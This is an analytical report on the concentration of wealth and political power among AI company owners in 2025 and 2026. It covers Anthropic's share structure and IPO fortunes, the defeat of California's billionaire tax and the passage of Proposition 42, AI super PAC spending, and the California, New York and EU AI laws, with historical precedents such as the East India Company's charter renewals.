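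Control of Anthropic is much more concentrated than ownership. The seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, but a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, so four people can outvote all the other shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the founders' power by electing four of the seven directors. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by arguing that concentrating control and capital in fewer hands makes AI less risky, which Konwinski disputes.

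Anthropic's founders promised earlier in 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, and they may well do so. However, Mother Jones' *The Anthropic IPO was a massive wealth transfer* (2026) reports that the company's filing calls such pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" and says they create no binding obligations.

### Anthropic's staff and the poorest third of households

On the day of the listing, the investment manager Steven Rattner, a former adviser to President Obama, published a comparison that spread quickly. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households* gives his numbers. About 5,300 Anthropic founders and employees held $433 billion in shares and similar rights, while the poorest third of US households, more than 45 million of them, had a combined net worth of $432 billion. (Mother Jones turned the households into 45 million people, a much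 smaller group.)

Rattner's figure for Anthropic is plausible. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* lists around 240 million shares for each founder. At the first day's closing price, the seven founders' shares are worth about $163 billion, which leaves $270 billion of Rattner's figure for employees. Noahpinion's *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* assumes a company value of $2 trillion and gives founders and employees $530 billion of it. At the closing value, the same share would be worth about $475 billion, somewhat above Rattner's figure.

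The household figure comes from the Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances and works out at about $9,600 per household. It is this low mostly because of debt. Net worth is what a household owns minus what it owes, so a group's total subtracts the debts of some families from the savings of others. If nine families have $10,000 each and a tenth family owes $80,000 more than it owns, the ten together have a net worth of only $10,000.

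This effect is large in the survey. *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), an article from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reports from the survey's tables that the median family in the poorest quarter has a net worth of $1,700 and that the quarter's average is negative. The quarter's total is therefore below zero, and anyone with one dollar and no debts has more wealth than all those families combined. The 11 million or so households in the poorest third but above the poorest quarter hold slightly more than the full $432 billion.

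Rattner's comparison is roughly correct but depends heavily on which households he counted. The poorest half of households has about $4.3 trillion, ten times the Anthropic total. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) notes that the shares fell 8.5% the next day, which put the employees and founders back below the households Rattner counted. Most of the employees and founders also could not sell freely for up to six months (a year for the founders), and many will owe tax when they do. The comparison shows how quickly a few thousand people became very rich, and how little tens of millions have after their debts. It does not show that the first group took the money from the second, or that the first group can block a law.

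### The largest fortunes

Elon Musk's estimated wealth on paper passed $1 trillion in June 2026, making him the first trillionaire. South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk becomes world’s first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, put his fortune at almost $1.05 trillion when SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June. It had fallen to $957 billion on Bloomberg's index by 24 June, according to TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026). It passed $1 trillion again in October but was down to $902 billion by 3 December, compared with $462 billion a year earlier.

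Forbes's separate estimate of Musk's fortune peaked much higher, at $1.45 trillion on 16 June, and fell to $962 billion eight days later (Inc. Russia, 2026). Estimates this volatile are a poor guide to anyone's influence, and much of Musk's fortune comes from cars, rockets and satellites rather than AI. Still, $902 billion is nearly 3% of annual US output, more than the roughly 2% Amodei gives for Rockefeller's fortune.

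Other fortunes tied to AI have fallen sharply. In November 2026, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang lost $44 billion and dropped out of the world's ten richest people, while Michael Dell lost $35 billion and Oracle's Larry Ellison $22 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). But the ten richest were still all American men, worth a combined $2.8 trillion.

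The rise is slower and steadier for the rich as a group. Herbst reports from the Federal Reserve's quarterly accounts that the top 1% of households held 32.5% of US wealth in the second quarter of 2026, up from 30.9% at the end of 2024 and the most since the series began in 1989. The 400 richest Americans, as ranked by Forbes, had $8 trillion in 2026, up from $6.6 trillion in 2025, and 15 of the 34 newcomers to the list had made their money in AI. In the earlier calculation of growth against delay, g was the yearly rate at which a group's wealth outgrows everyone else's. These figures imply a g of about 0.05 for the top 1% and 0.1 for the Forbes 400, far below the 0.35 at which a five-year lag became too long. One good or bad year in the stock market could change either estimate a lot.

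The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that income inequality, by contrast, fell slightly, with modest gains for poorer families and declines at the top. According to Bureaucracy Times, part of the fall is illusory because the earlier survey measured incomes in 2021, when profits from selling shares were exceptionally high. Either way, the survey shows no surge in incomes at the top by 2025.

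### Evidence of competition

No AI company has stayed ahead year after year, so the leading companies are not entrenched in their own market. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead for about a year from March 2023. Between March 2024 and March 2025, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI all spent time in first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic then struggled in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its new models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

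Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, and in late 2025 it put the average gap at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much, and neither covers 2026 models. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. In Europe, the French company Mistral reached a valuation of €11.7 billion in 2025 after an investment by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

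The price of any given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 estimated that matching the test score of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) in November 2022 and $0.07 two years later. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models again in 2026 and told investors that it might cut them further, which a company with a secure monopoly would have little reason to do.

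The contrast with Standard Oil makes Carvalho's hold-up problem less likely for now, because a business can switch suppliers or run a slightly older open-weight model itself.

But this evidence has gaps. The lead has mostly passed among the same few American companies. Entrants still need chips from Nvidia or a cloud company's data centre, so companies further up the supply chain can dominate even while model developers compete. The price of a 2022 level of ability is a poor guide to what companies charge for their best models, which may be the ones that matter commercially. A three-month lag would also matter far more if AI began to speed up AI research, because the leader could use those months to pull further ahead.

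### Why rivals can enrich the same owners

Competition between AI companies redistributes wealth among their owners, but it does not necessarily reduce the owners' total. The richest tenth of US households hold more than 87% of company shares and mutual funds, according to an April 2026 Yahoo Finance article that marcus reposted on an internet forum in *Richest 1% Has More Than The 90% At The Bottom, In USA*. This is a second-hand source, but the Federal Reserve has long published similar figures. ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households* reports from the Fed's 2025 survey that 56% of families own some stock, including through retirement accounts, but the median holding among them is only $77,400.

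The distribution of wealth depends less on which AI company leads than on whether competition reduces profits. Suppose two AI companies are worth $1.5 trillion each, and the richest tenth own 87% of both. If the first loses half its value to the second, its founders are much poorer, but the richest tenth still have $2.61 trillion. If competition instead lowers prices until the two companies are worth $2 trillion together, the holdings of the richest tenth fall to $1.74 trillion and customers keep the difference.

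The same investors often own shares in competing AI companies. Alphabet develops its own models, sells computing power to Anthropic and has a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Microsoft, long OpenAI's main backer, and Nvidia both bought Anthropic shares in the private sale. Index funds automatically buy shares in every company in the index they track, and one analytics firm expected them to take up to 30% of the shares Anthropic had offered by the end of 2026. Some of that money belongs to ordinary savers, so widespread share ownership could spread the gains, but people who save through retirement funds have no say in how Anthropic uses its influence.

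Anthropic has kept little profit from its growth so far, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 even as revenue jumped. Its founders became rich because investors expect large profits later. If competition keeps profits low, those investors have overpaid, and much of this new wealth will disappear even without any safeguard.

### What an index of AI power would need

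All these figures measure resources, and a company with large resources might still have little political power. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 conference paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a way to measure power itself. They have not yet built the index, and they want a panel from industry, government, universities and civil society to settle its details through a Delphi survey.

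They start from a definition by the political scientist Robert Dahl, in which power is a relation between two parties. One party has power over another to the extent that it can change what the other does. It therefore makes little sense to give a company a single power score, because it may have great power over its customers and hardly any over a court. Kim and colleagues also warn against treating money as if it were power. They would describe each relation along several dimensions, which for an AI company and a legislature might look like this:

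| Dimension | Meaning | Example | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources that one party can use | Revenue, computing power, fortunes | Fairly good |
| Means | Ways of using them | Lobbying, or a threat to build data centres elsewhere | Partial |
| Scope | Actions of the other party that might change | Delaying or weakening a tax | Partial |
| Degree | How much the probability of each action changes | A popular tax becomes less likely to pass | Almost none |
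| Costs | What using or resisting the power costs each party | Lobbyists' fees, or lost investment if the tax passes | Very little |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the technology industry is gaining power over universities, governments and the public. Their evidence is mostly about the bases of power, such as rising private investment, cheaper hardware and the wide availability of capable models. Wide availability is also evidence of competition, so it could count for or against concentration until someone measures the other dimensions of power.

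The question of timing depends most on how far AI companies and their owners can block popular limits on their power, because entrenchment means that a majority that wants a limit can no longer get one. A researcher could collect proposed limits that have clear public support and compare how often they become law with how often equally popular proposals do when these companies don't oppose them. In Gilens and Page's data, changes that 80% of Americans wanted happened about 43% of the time. If equally popular limits on AI owners succeeded only 10% of the time, and officials also failed to enforce the ones that passed, that would be a sign of entrenchment. If the limits succeeded at the usual rate, the owners would not be entrenched, even if they had trillions of dollars.

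The comparison should start with proposals that pollsters have tested rather than with bills, because a powerful company may keep a bill from being written at all. It would still miss companies' influence over what people want. It would also have few cases to draw on. If ten proposals each had a 43% chance of success, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that two or fewer succeeded, and a country might need several elections to produce ten good tests.

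Other, weaker signs could appear sooner. One, proposed by Drago and Laine, is a rising share of government revenue from taxes on AI companies. Another is owners continuing to win political fights after their company has lost its commercial lead or their fortunes have fallen. If their power disappears when share prices drop, it is not entrenched, and the share price falls of November 2026 suggest that much of today's paper wealth could still disappear this way.

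## Attempts to pass safeguards in 2025 and 2026

A fortune can pay for a political campaign even if it later disappears. In 2026 some of the richest people in California spent hundreds of millions of dollars campaigning against a tax on billionaires, and the tax was defeated. People with money from AI also spent heavily on the congressional elections, with less success. California, New York and the European Union brought in rules for companies that build advanced AI, but few of those rules limit the companies' market power or their owners' wealth.

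### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the assets of anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in California on 1 January 2026. The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West proposed it to offset federal health care cuts that the union expected to cost the state $100 billion over five years, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Ninety percent of the revenue would have gone to health care and most of the rest to education and food assistance.

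The tax would have been a democratic safeguard because it would have reduced some of the largest fortunes in the technology industry and spread part of the gains, though the union did not write it as a response to AI. Three economists, two of whom helped design the tax, estimated that it would raise at least $107 billion. The Los Angeles Times calculated in *The millions spent by California billionaires against Prop. 40* (2026) that Google's co-founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg would together have owed 40% of that.

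California voters rejected Proposition 40, a billionaire tax, by 52.8% to 47.2% in the 9 November count reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. The state is due to post certified results by 11 December 2026, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results* page.

#### How much each side spent

Totals for the opposition vary because sources count different things. The Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026) gives the highest total. The donor lists of the state's campaign-finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC, 2026), give the most detailed figures.

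| Reported total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $333 million | Money raised by the main opposing committee, Building a Better California | ABC News |
| $378 million | Donations from all ultra-wealthy opponents | Jefferson Public Radio |
| $388 million | Top donors' gifts against Proposition 40 and for two rival measures | Sum of FPPC totals |
| Over $500 million | Spending against Proposition 40 and for the two rival measures | Los Angeles Times |

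Building a Better California, which Brin founded, gave $158.5 million to the campaign against Proposition 40, $59.0 million to the campaign for Proposition 41 and $159.2 million to the campaign for Proposition 42. Either rival measure could have cancelled the tax by winning more votes than Proposition 40. The three amounts add up to $376.7 million, so the $378 million total probably describes mostly the same money. The committee's reported $333 million is about $44 million lower, and later donations may explain the difference. The figure of more than $500 million is hard to reconcile with the official lists, unless it includes money for measures that their sponsors withdrew before the vote.

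Supporters of the tax raised $33.5 million. Their opponents had about eleven times as much across the three campaigns, or about five times as much counting only the campaign against Proposition 40. Supporters had spent nearly all of their money on collecting signatures. By 17 October they had $1.6 million left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A butter knife against a nuclear arsenal* (2026), while their opponents were advertising on television and in video games.

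#### What the donors stood to gain

The opponents' $378 million was about 0.35% of the estimated tax. As a group, they could expect to save more than the campaign cost if it lowered the tax's chance of passing by more than about a third of a percentage point. The revenue was worth about $2,700 to an ordinary Californian, too little to justify a large donation.

By October, only about 30 of the state's roughly 260 billionaires, or their spouses, had given money to oppose the tax. The others could benefit from the campaign without contributing. But Brin's $102 million was less than 1% of his estimated tax bill, so he had good reason to give regardless of what the others did. This fits Acemoglu's model of landowners, in which each owner gains more from paying for influence when there are fewer owners.

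The billionaires were divided over the wealth tax. Huang told CBS News that he didn't mind paying it. Zuckerberg planned to leave California because selling shares to pay the tax would have reduced his control of Meta. Meta then created non-voting shares that would let him raise the money without giving up votes, and he agreed to stay for eight years. The tax might therefore have reduced his fortune but not his control of Meta.

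#### Other reasons for the defeat

Opposition to Proposition 40 extended beyond billionaires to Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Teachers Association, the California Medical Association and Planned Parenthood's California organisation. California relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, and opponents feared that a one-time tax would drive those people away and reduce state revenue every year afterwards. The head of Planned Parenthood's California organisation said the group would support a state or national wealth tax, but that this one would do more harm than good.

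Economists disagreed about that risk. A Stanford University study concluded that the tax might raise only about $30 billion, because billionaires who had already left had taken about $540 billion with them. Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, supported the tax and noted that venture investment in California had grown since the union proposed it. Even with revenue of only $30 billion, the opponents' spending would have paid off if it lowered the chance of passage by 1.3 percentage points.

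The threat to leave is a form of informal power that works even if nobody buys an advertisement. A governor who believes the threat may oppose the tax out of honest concern for the budget, which makes it difficult to separate objections on the merits from the influence of wealth.

Support for the tax fell from 48% in August to 42% in October in polls by the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California's billionaire tax failed to get the support many had anticipated* (2026). Advertising or the public quarrel among Democrats may have caused the fall. The economist John Matsusaka said that money does not change people's values on core issues but can exploit uncertainty. In the AP Voter Poll, only about half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 supported the tax, so many Californians with no fortune to protect evidently had doubts about it.

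The better-funded side doesn't always win such votes. Proposition 41 lost even though its supporters raised twice as much as its opponents. Ballotpedia's *How election results are made official* (2026) found that the side with more money won or was leading in 64% of the 97 state ballot measures that attracted donations in 2026, compared with 73% from 2016 to 2025. The 2026 rate was similar whether that side supported a measure (43 of 68) or opposed one (19 of 29), but it was 59% when both sides raised money. These rates don't show whether the money affected the results, because donors may prefer causes that were likely to win anyway.

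Voters approved other taxes on the rich. Californians voted by about 60% to 40% to make permanent an existing surcharge on incomes above roughly $360,000. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado's adopted higher rates for high earners. But much of the new wealth from AI is in shares that have risen in price, and income taxes do not apply to those gains until the owner sells.

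The campaign against Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, made the California surcharge more expensive to defend. Tia Orr, a union leader, said that support for the surcharge fell as voters saw advertisements against the tax. Her union and its allies spent $80 million on the surcharge, even though it had almost no organised opposition. Wealthy donors can thus make one safeguard harder to win by campaigning against another.

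Proposition 40 lacked majority support in August, before most of the advertising, so its defeat is not evidence that the owners are entrenched. But the campaign against it shows that owners can organize very large opposition within months, at a cost that is trivial compared with what they stand to lose.

### Proposition 42, a rule against later rules

Californians approved Proposition 42 at the same election. The Associated Press called the result on 13 November. That day, the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026) put the "yes" vote at just over 51%, with about 96% of votes counted. CBS News reported a later count, also uncertified, of 51.3% to 48.7%. The measure would have failed if about one voter in 75 had switched from "yes" to "no".

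As filed, the *Retirement and Personal Savings Protection Act of 2026* (Oneto, 2026) adds an article to California's constitution that prohibits taxes "on the ownership or control" of personal property, which includes shares, business interests, digital assets and intellectual property. The ban covers any state law or constitutional provision enacted on or after 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. It exempts real-estate taxes and any tax the state was already collecting by the end of 2025. California can still tax income, including profits from selling shares.

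A second ban covers retroactive taxes, including taxes on people who lived in California before the tax took effect. Proposition 40 applied to people who were residents on 1 January 2026 so that they could not avoid the tax by moving away during the campaign. The ban rules out residency dates like this, so billionaires could avoid a future tax by leaving after it is announced but before it takes effect. The legislature may still pass a retroactive tax in an emergency, but only if it reaches back no more than a year and the money goes towards the emergency.

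Oneto's text also requires the attorney general to appoint an independent lawyer, at the state's expense, to defend the measure in court if the governor and the attorney general both refuse to do so. A later government that dislikes the ban therefore cannot get rid of it by declining to defend it.

Voters can lift the ban by amending the constitution again, which takes a simple majority. Robert Perlmutter, a San Francisco lawyer, told reporters that a single amendment could both lift the ban and impose a tax (Hindustan Times, *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*). The health-care union has said it may try again in 2028. Another campaign would cost tens of millions of dollars, and the union would have to persuade voters to reverse their decision.

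California legislators have lost the power to pass a wealth tax on their own, though they had hardly used it. Yu, Hwang and Kuang report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that the few proposals made since 2020 never got out of committee, although Democrats held more than two thirds of the seats in both houses. The loss matters most for Democrats who liked the idea of a wealth tax but thought the union's version was badly written, because they can no longer pass a better one themselves.

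Supporters advertised the measure as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, and firefighters' and police unions backed it. The health-care union called the advertising misleading because Proposition 40 exempted ordinary retirement savings. Other labour leaders replied that a loophole in the proposition would have let legislators tax everyone's savings later.

The advocacy group GrowSF recommended a "yes" vote in *Proposition 42* (2026). It called the measure a "constitutional lockout" and acknowledged that the list of protected assets reads like the portfolios of the measure's funders. It argued that constitutions exist partly to define what a state may tax, and that a future majority can amend this provision just as the present one enacted it. This is a serious argument, since the early federal income tax also needed a constitutional amendment. But a union would find it harder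 to fund another vote because it has to raise the money from its members' wages, while owners who gave 0.35% of a possible tax bill can easily do so again.

The official analysis in the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes* found that the measure could make it "somewhat harder" for the state to raise taxes. That may be right for ordinary budgets, but the effect on concentrated wealth is larger because the measure removes the one kind of state tax that could apply to a fortune in shares before its owner sells them.

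### AI money in the congressional elections

Two networks of super PACs spent AI industry money on the 2026 congressional elections. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that such groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

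Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation under a single set of national rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not use the money for elections.

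#### The defeat of Alex Bores

The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

The result was not a simple win for the industry, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and the district will probably not get a congressman who favours lighter rules. Bores also had more money on his side than Leading the Future spent against him. But other legislators may have noticed that a sponsor of an AI law attracted $8 million of hostile advertising. If some of them now avoid writing such laws, the spending worked, though election results would not show it.

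#### Why win rates mislead

After the primary, the networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on candidates who were almost certain to win.

A group's win rate is weak evidence of its influence when most of its candidates are running in safe seats. For example, a group might back 45 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and five who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it can expect to win 93% of its races. If its money raises the five candidates' chances to 60%, a large effect, its expected win rate rises only to 94%. A better measure would compare the group's candidates with similar ones it did not support, in races that were equally close beforehand.

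Groups that give money to candidates who will win anyway are more likely to gain access than to change who holds office. A senator who did not need the help may still take a donor's call, and the donor can show other politicians a long list of winners it has supported.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost in November. The industry's largest loss was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But Democrats did well across the country, so many of these Republicans would have lost even without AI money. The money could not overcome a strong swing to the Democrats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

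AI fortunes funded both networks, which disagreed mainly about how strictly to regulate the technology. Neither campaigned mainly for taxing those fortunes or limiting the companies' size. Divisions among wealthy owners helped American reformers before 1914 because merchants and oil producers wanted to restrain other companies' market power. The division between Anthropic's supporters and OpenAI's could help pass safety laws but leave both groups of owners as rich as before.

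### State laws on AI

California's first attempt at a law on the most capable AI models, SB 1047, was introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes or face possible lawsuits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The law also provides for planning a public computing cluster, the only provision that directly concerns the concentration of economic power.

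Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and has barred them from using it in ways that discriminate. The law protects workers from unfair decisions but does not address who owns the AI systems.

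In both California and New York, opposition weakened the rules but did not stop them. That could be evidence of influence over the content of laws, or it could reflect a reasonable fear of burdening small developers or driving research elsewhere. The fines and exemptions in the final law are a better guide to influence than whether a safety law passed.

### The fight over federal preemption

Through preemption, Congress could override state AI laws with a national law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Like Proposition 42, the moratorium would have blocked rules that nobody had written yet. It would have done so without a public vote and without replacing state rules with national safety rules.

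On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision preempting state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed it, as had children's safety groups. Several of the largest technology companies wanted relief from state laws, so the vote is strong evidence that they could not yet get whatever they wanted from Congress. Supporters tried that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and failed again.

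In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so California's and New York's statutes remained valid unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them. The order could still discourage smaller states from passing AI laws, since they may not want to risk a lawsuit or lose federal money.

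Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national rulebook during the 2026 elections. Companies complain legitimately about having to follow fifty different laws, and national rules that override state laws need not weaken protection if they are strict. But one lobbying campaign in Washington could then settle the matter for the whole country, which is a danger for anyone who wants to limit the concentration of economic power. When states can pass their own laws, companies have to win in many capitals, and a safeguard that fails in one state can be tried in another.

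### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police", and it has no legal force.

Because the accord is voluntary, it is not a democratic safeguard. Its main commitments do not include limits on market share, political spending or private wealth. It might still help legislators write better laws if auditors publish their findings, but companies might also use it to argue that legislation is no longer necessary.

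### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT. The original text sorted uses of AI by risk and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Legislators had to add them during negotiations. Critics of early regulation can fairly cite this as an example of lawmakers regulating a technology before they knew which part of it would matter most.

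Starting early also helped, because a bill was already before the legislature when general-purpose models became important. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. The French developer Mistral had lobbied for lighter treatment, with help from a former French digital minister. The final act kept binding rules in a reduced form and became law in August 2024.

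Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2025, including documenting every model and assessing the risks of the most capable ones. The Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. If Anthropic's revenue continued for a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion, some two thousand times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

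The EU postponed another part of the act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Critics blamed pressure from industry and the US government. Both could be true, and companies can use delays in an understaffed standards process to argue for postponing the rules.

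### How long the laws took, and what they cover

The lags below run from the first serious proposal to the date the rules became or will become binding. They are minimums, because effective enforcement may take longer. The table includes the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat competitors and customers, although it is not mainly about AI.

| Measure | First proposal | Binding from | Lag in years | Main subject |
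|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | February 2024 (as SB 1047) | January 2026 | 1.9 | Safety |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 | Safety |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment | February 2023 | January 2026 | 2.9 | Discrimination |
| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5.3 | Safety and rights |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6.6 | Safety and rights |
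| EU AI Act, regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7.3 | Safety and rights |
| EU Digital Markets Act | December 2020 | March 2024 | 3.2 | Concentration |
| California wealth tax | 2020 | Not enacted | 6 so far | Concentration |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Never binding | None | Safety |

The American state laws took two or three years, while reformers needed roughly twenty to win antitrust enforcement and a lasting income tax. This comparison makes present efforts look better than they are, because publishing a safety plan costs companies far less than being broken up or taxed. The state laws show that legislatures can act on AI in time to matter, but not that they could act as quickly against the owners' main interests.

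Measures that block or delay limits can move even faster. Proposition 42 should take effect in mid-December 2026, about eleven months after Oneto filed its final text. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules took about eight months from proposal to law. A ban or a delay is simpler to write than a working regulatory system, so money may not explain the difference. The difference still favours owners, who can get a safeguard postponed after it has passed but before it takes effect. The failure of the ten-year moratorium shows that they don't always succeed.

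Only two of the measures in the table mainly address concentration. The Digital Markets Act became binding in little more than three years, despite opposition from some of the world's richest companies, so a democratic legislature can restrain market power after it has formed. But nearly all the companies it covers are foreign, most of them American. European legislators therefore had less reason to fear losing the companies' taxes, jobs or campaign donations than legislators in Washington and Sacramento, whose budgets depend on the companies they would have to restrain.

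## Staged and reversible safeguards: designs and their record

Legislators may find it hard to restrain a large company they depend on for revenue, but they can sometimes set terms while the company is small or still wants something from them. They can also write the terms so that a later government can correct mistakes, as Collingridge recommended. Governments have tried these approaches through expiry dates, interim agreements, laws that take effect after a delay or once a measured threshold is passed, and public ownership of part of an industry's income before the industry grows rich.

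### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law or a legal privilege on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A company that wants to keep its privilege has to ask for renewal, and legislators can refuse or attach new conditions.

The English East India Company received a monopoly on trade with Asia in 1600 and later ruled much of India with its own army. It lent money to the British government and had many friends in Parliament. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to put the company under outside commissioners, but the company campaigned against it and King George III got the House of Lords to reject it. Parliament had more success when the company's charter came up for renewal:

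| Year | What changed at the renewal |
|---|---|
| 1793 | The company keeps its monopoly for 20 years but must carry a little cargo for other merchants |
| 1813 | It loses the monopoly on trade with India and keeps the one on trade with China |
| 1833 | It loses the China monopoly and has to stop trading, but governs India for another 20 years |
| 1853 | It loses the right to choose India's senior civil servants, and its charter no longer has a fixed term |

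In 1858, after a large rebellion in India, Parliament ended the company's rule altogether.

The renewal dates helped the company's opponents organise. Merchants in Liverpool and Glasgow, whom the monopoly kept out of the India trade, knew years ahead when Parliament would have to vote, and petitioned against the monopoly before the 1813 renewal. But it took 40 years to remove the company's trading privileges, and in that time it conquered large parts of India. The 1833 act also guaranteed its shareholders a yearly dividend of 10.5%, which Indian taxpayers funded. Indians and most people in Britain had no vote on any of this, so the renewals are not a model of a democratic safeguard.

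The United States let the charters of two powerful companies lapse. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States for 20 years in 1791. In 1811 its renewal failed by one vote in the House, and the vice president broke a tie against it in the Senate. The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, fought harder for renewal. Its president, Nicholas Biddle, lent money to congressmen and newspaper editors, and both houses voted to renew the charter in 1832. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill and won re-election that autumn, and the charter lapsed in 1836. Because the charter expired unless a new law renewed it, the bank's opponents could end it without a majority in either house.

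Letting the national banks' charters expire also did harm. The government struggled to finance the War of 1812 without a national bank, which is why Congress created the second one. After 1836 the country had no central bank until the Federal Reserve opened in 1914. Congress gave the Federal Reserve's regional banks 20-year charters too, but removed the expiry date in 1927, years before the charters would have ended.

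Expiry dates often fail because legislatures keep renewing the law or make it permanent. The US tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were temporary, partly because Senate rules made it easier to pass tax cuts that would not add to deficits after ten years. Most were due to end in 2010. Congress extended them for two years and then, in January 2013, made most of them permanent for everyone except people with very high incomes. It did much the same in 2025 with the temporary income-tax cuts of 2017. In both cases, people had planned around the lower rates, so letting them expire looked like a tax rise.

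The length of the term also matters more if AI speeds up change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while legislatures keep to their usual timetables. At that pace, a 20-year charter would cover two centuries of technological change at today's rate, and a two-year term would be closer to what Parliament intended in 1793.

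### Interim agreements

An interim agreement settles only what the parties need to start work and commits them to negotiate permanent terms later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a precedent from the early space age. (Forethought is a research organisation, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work.)

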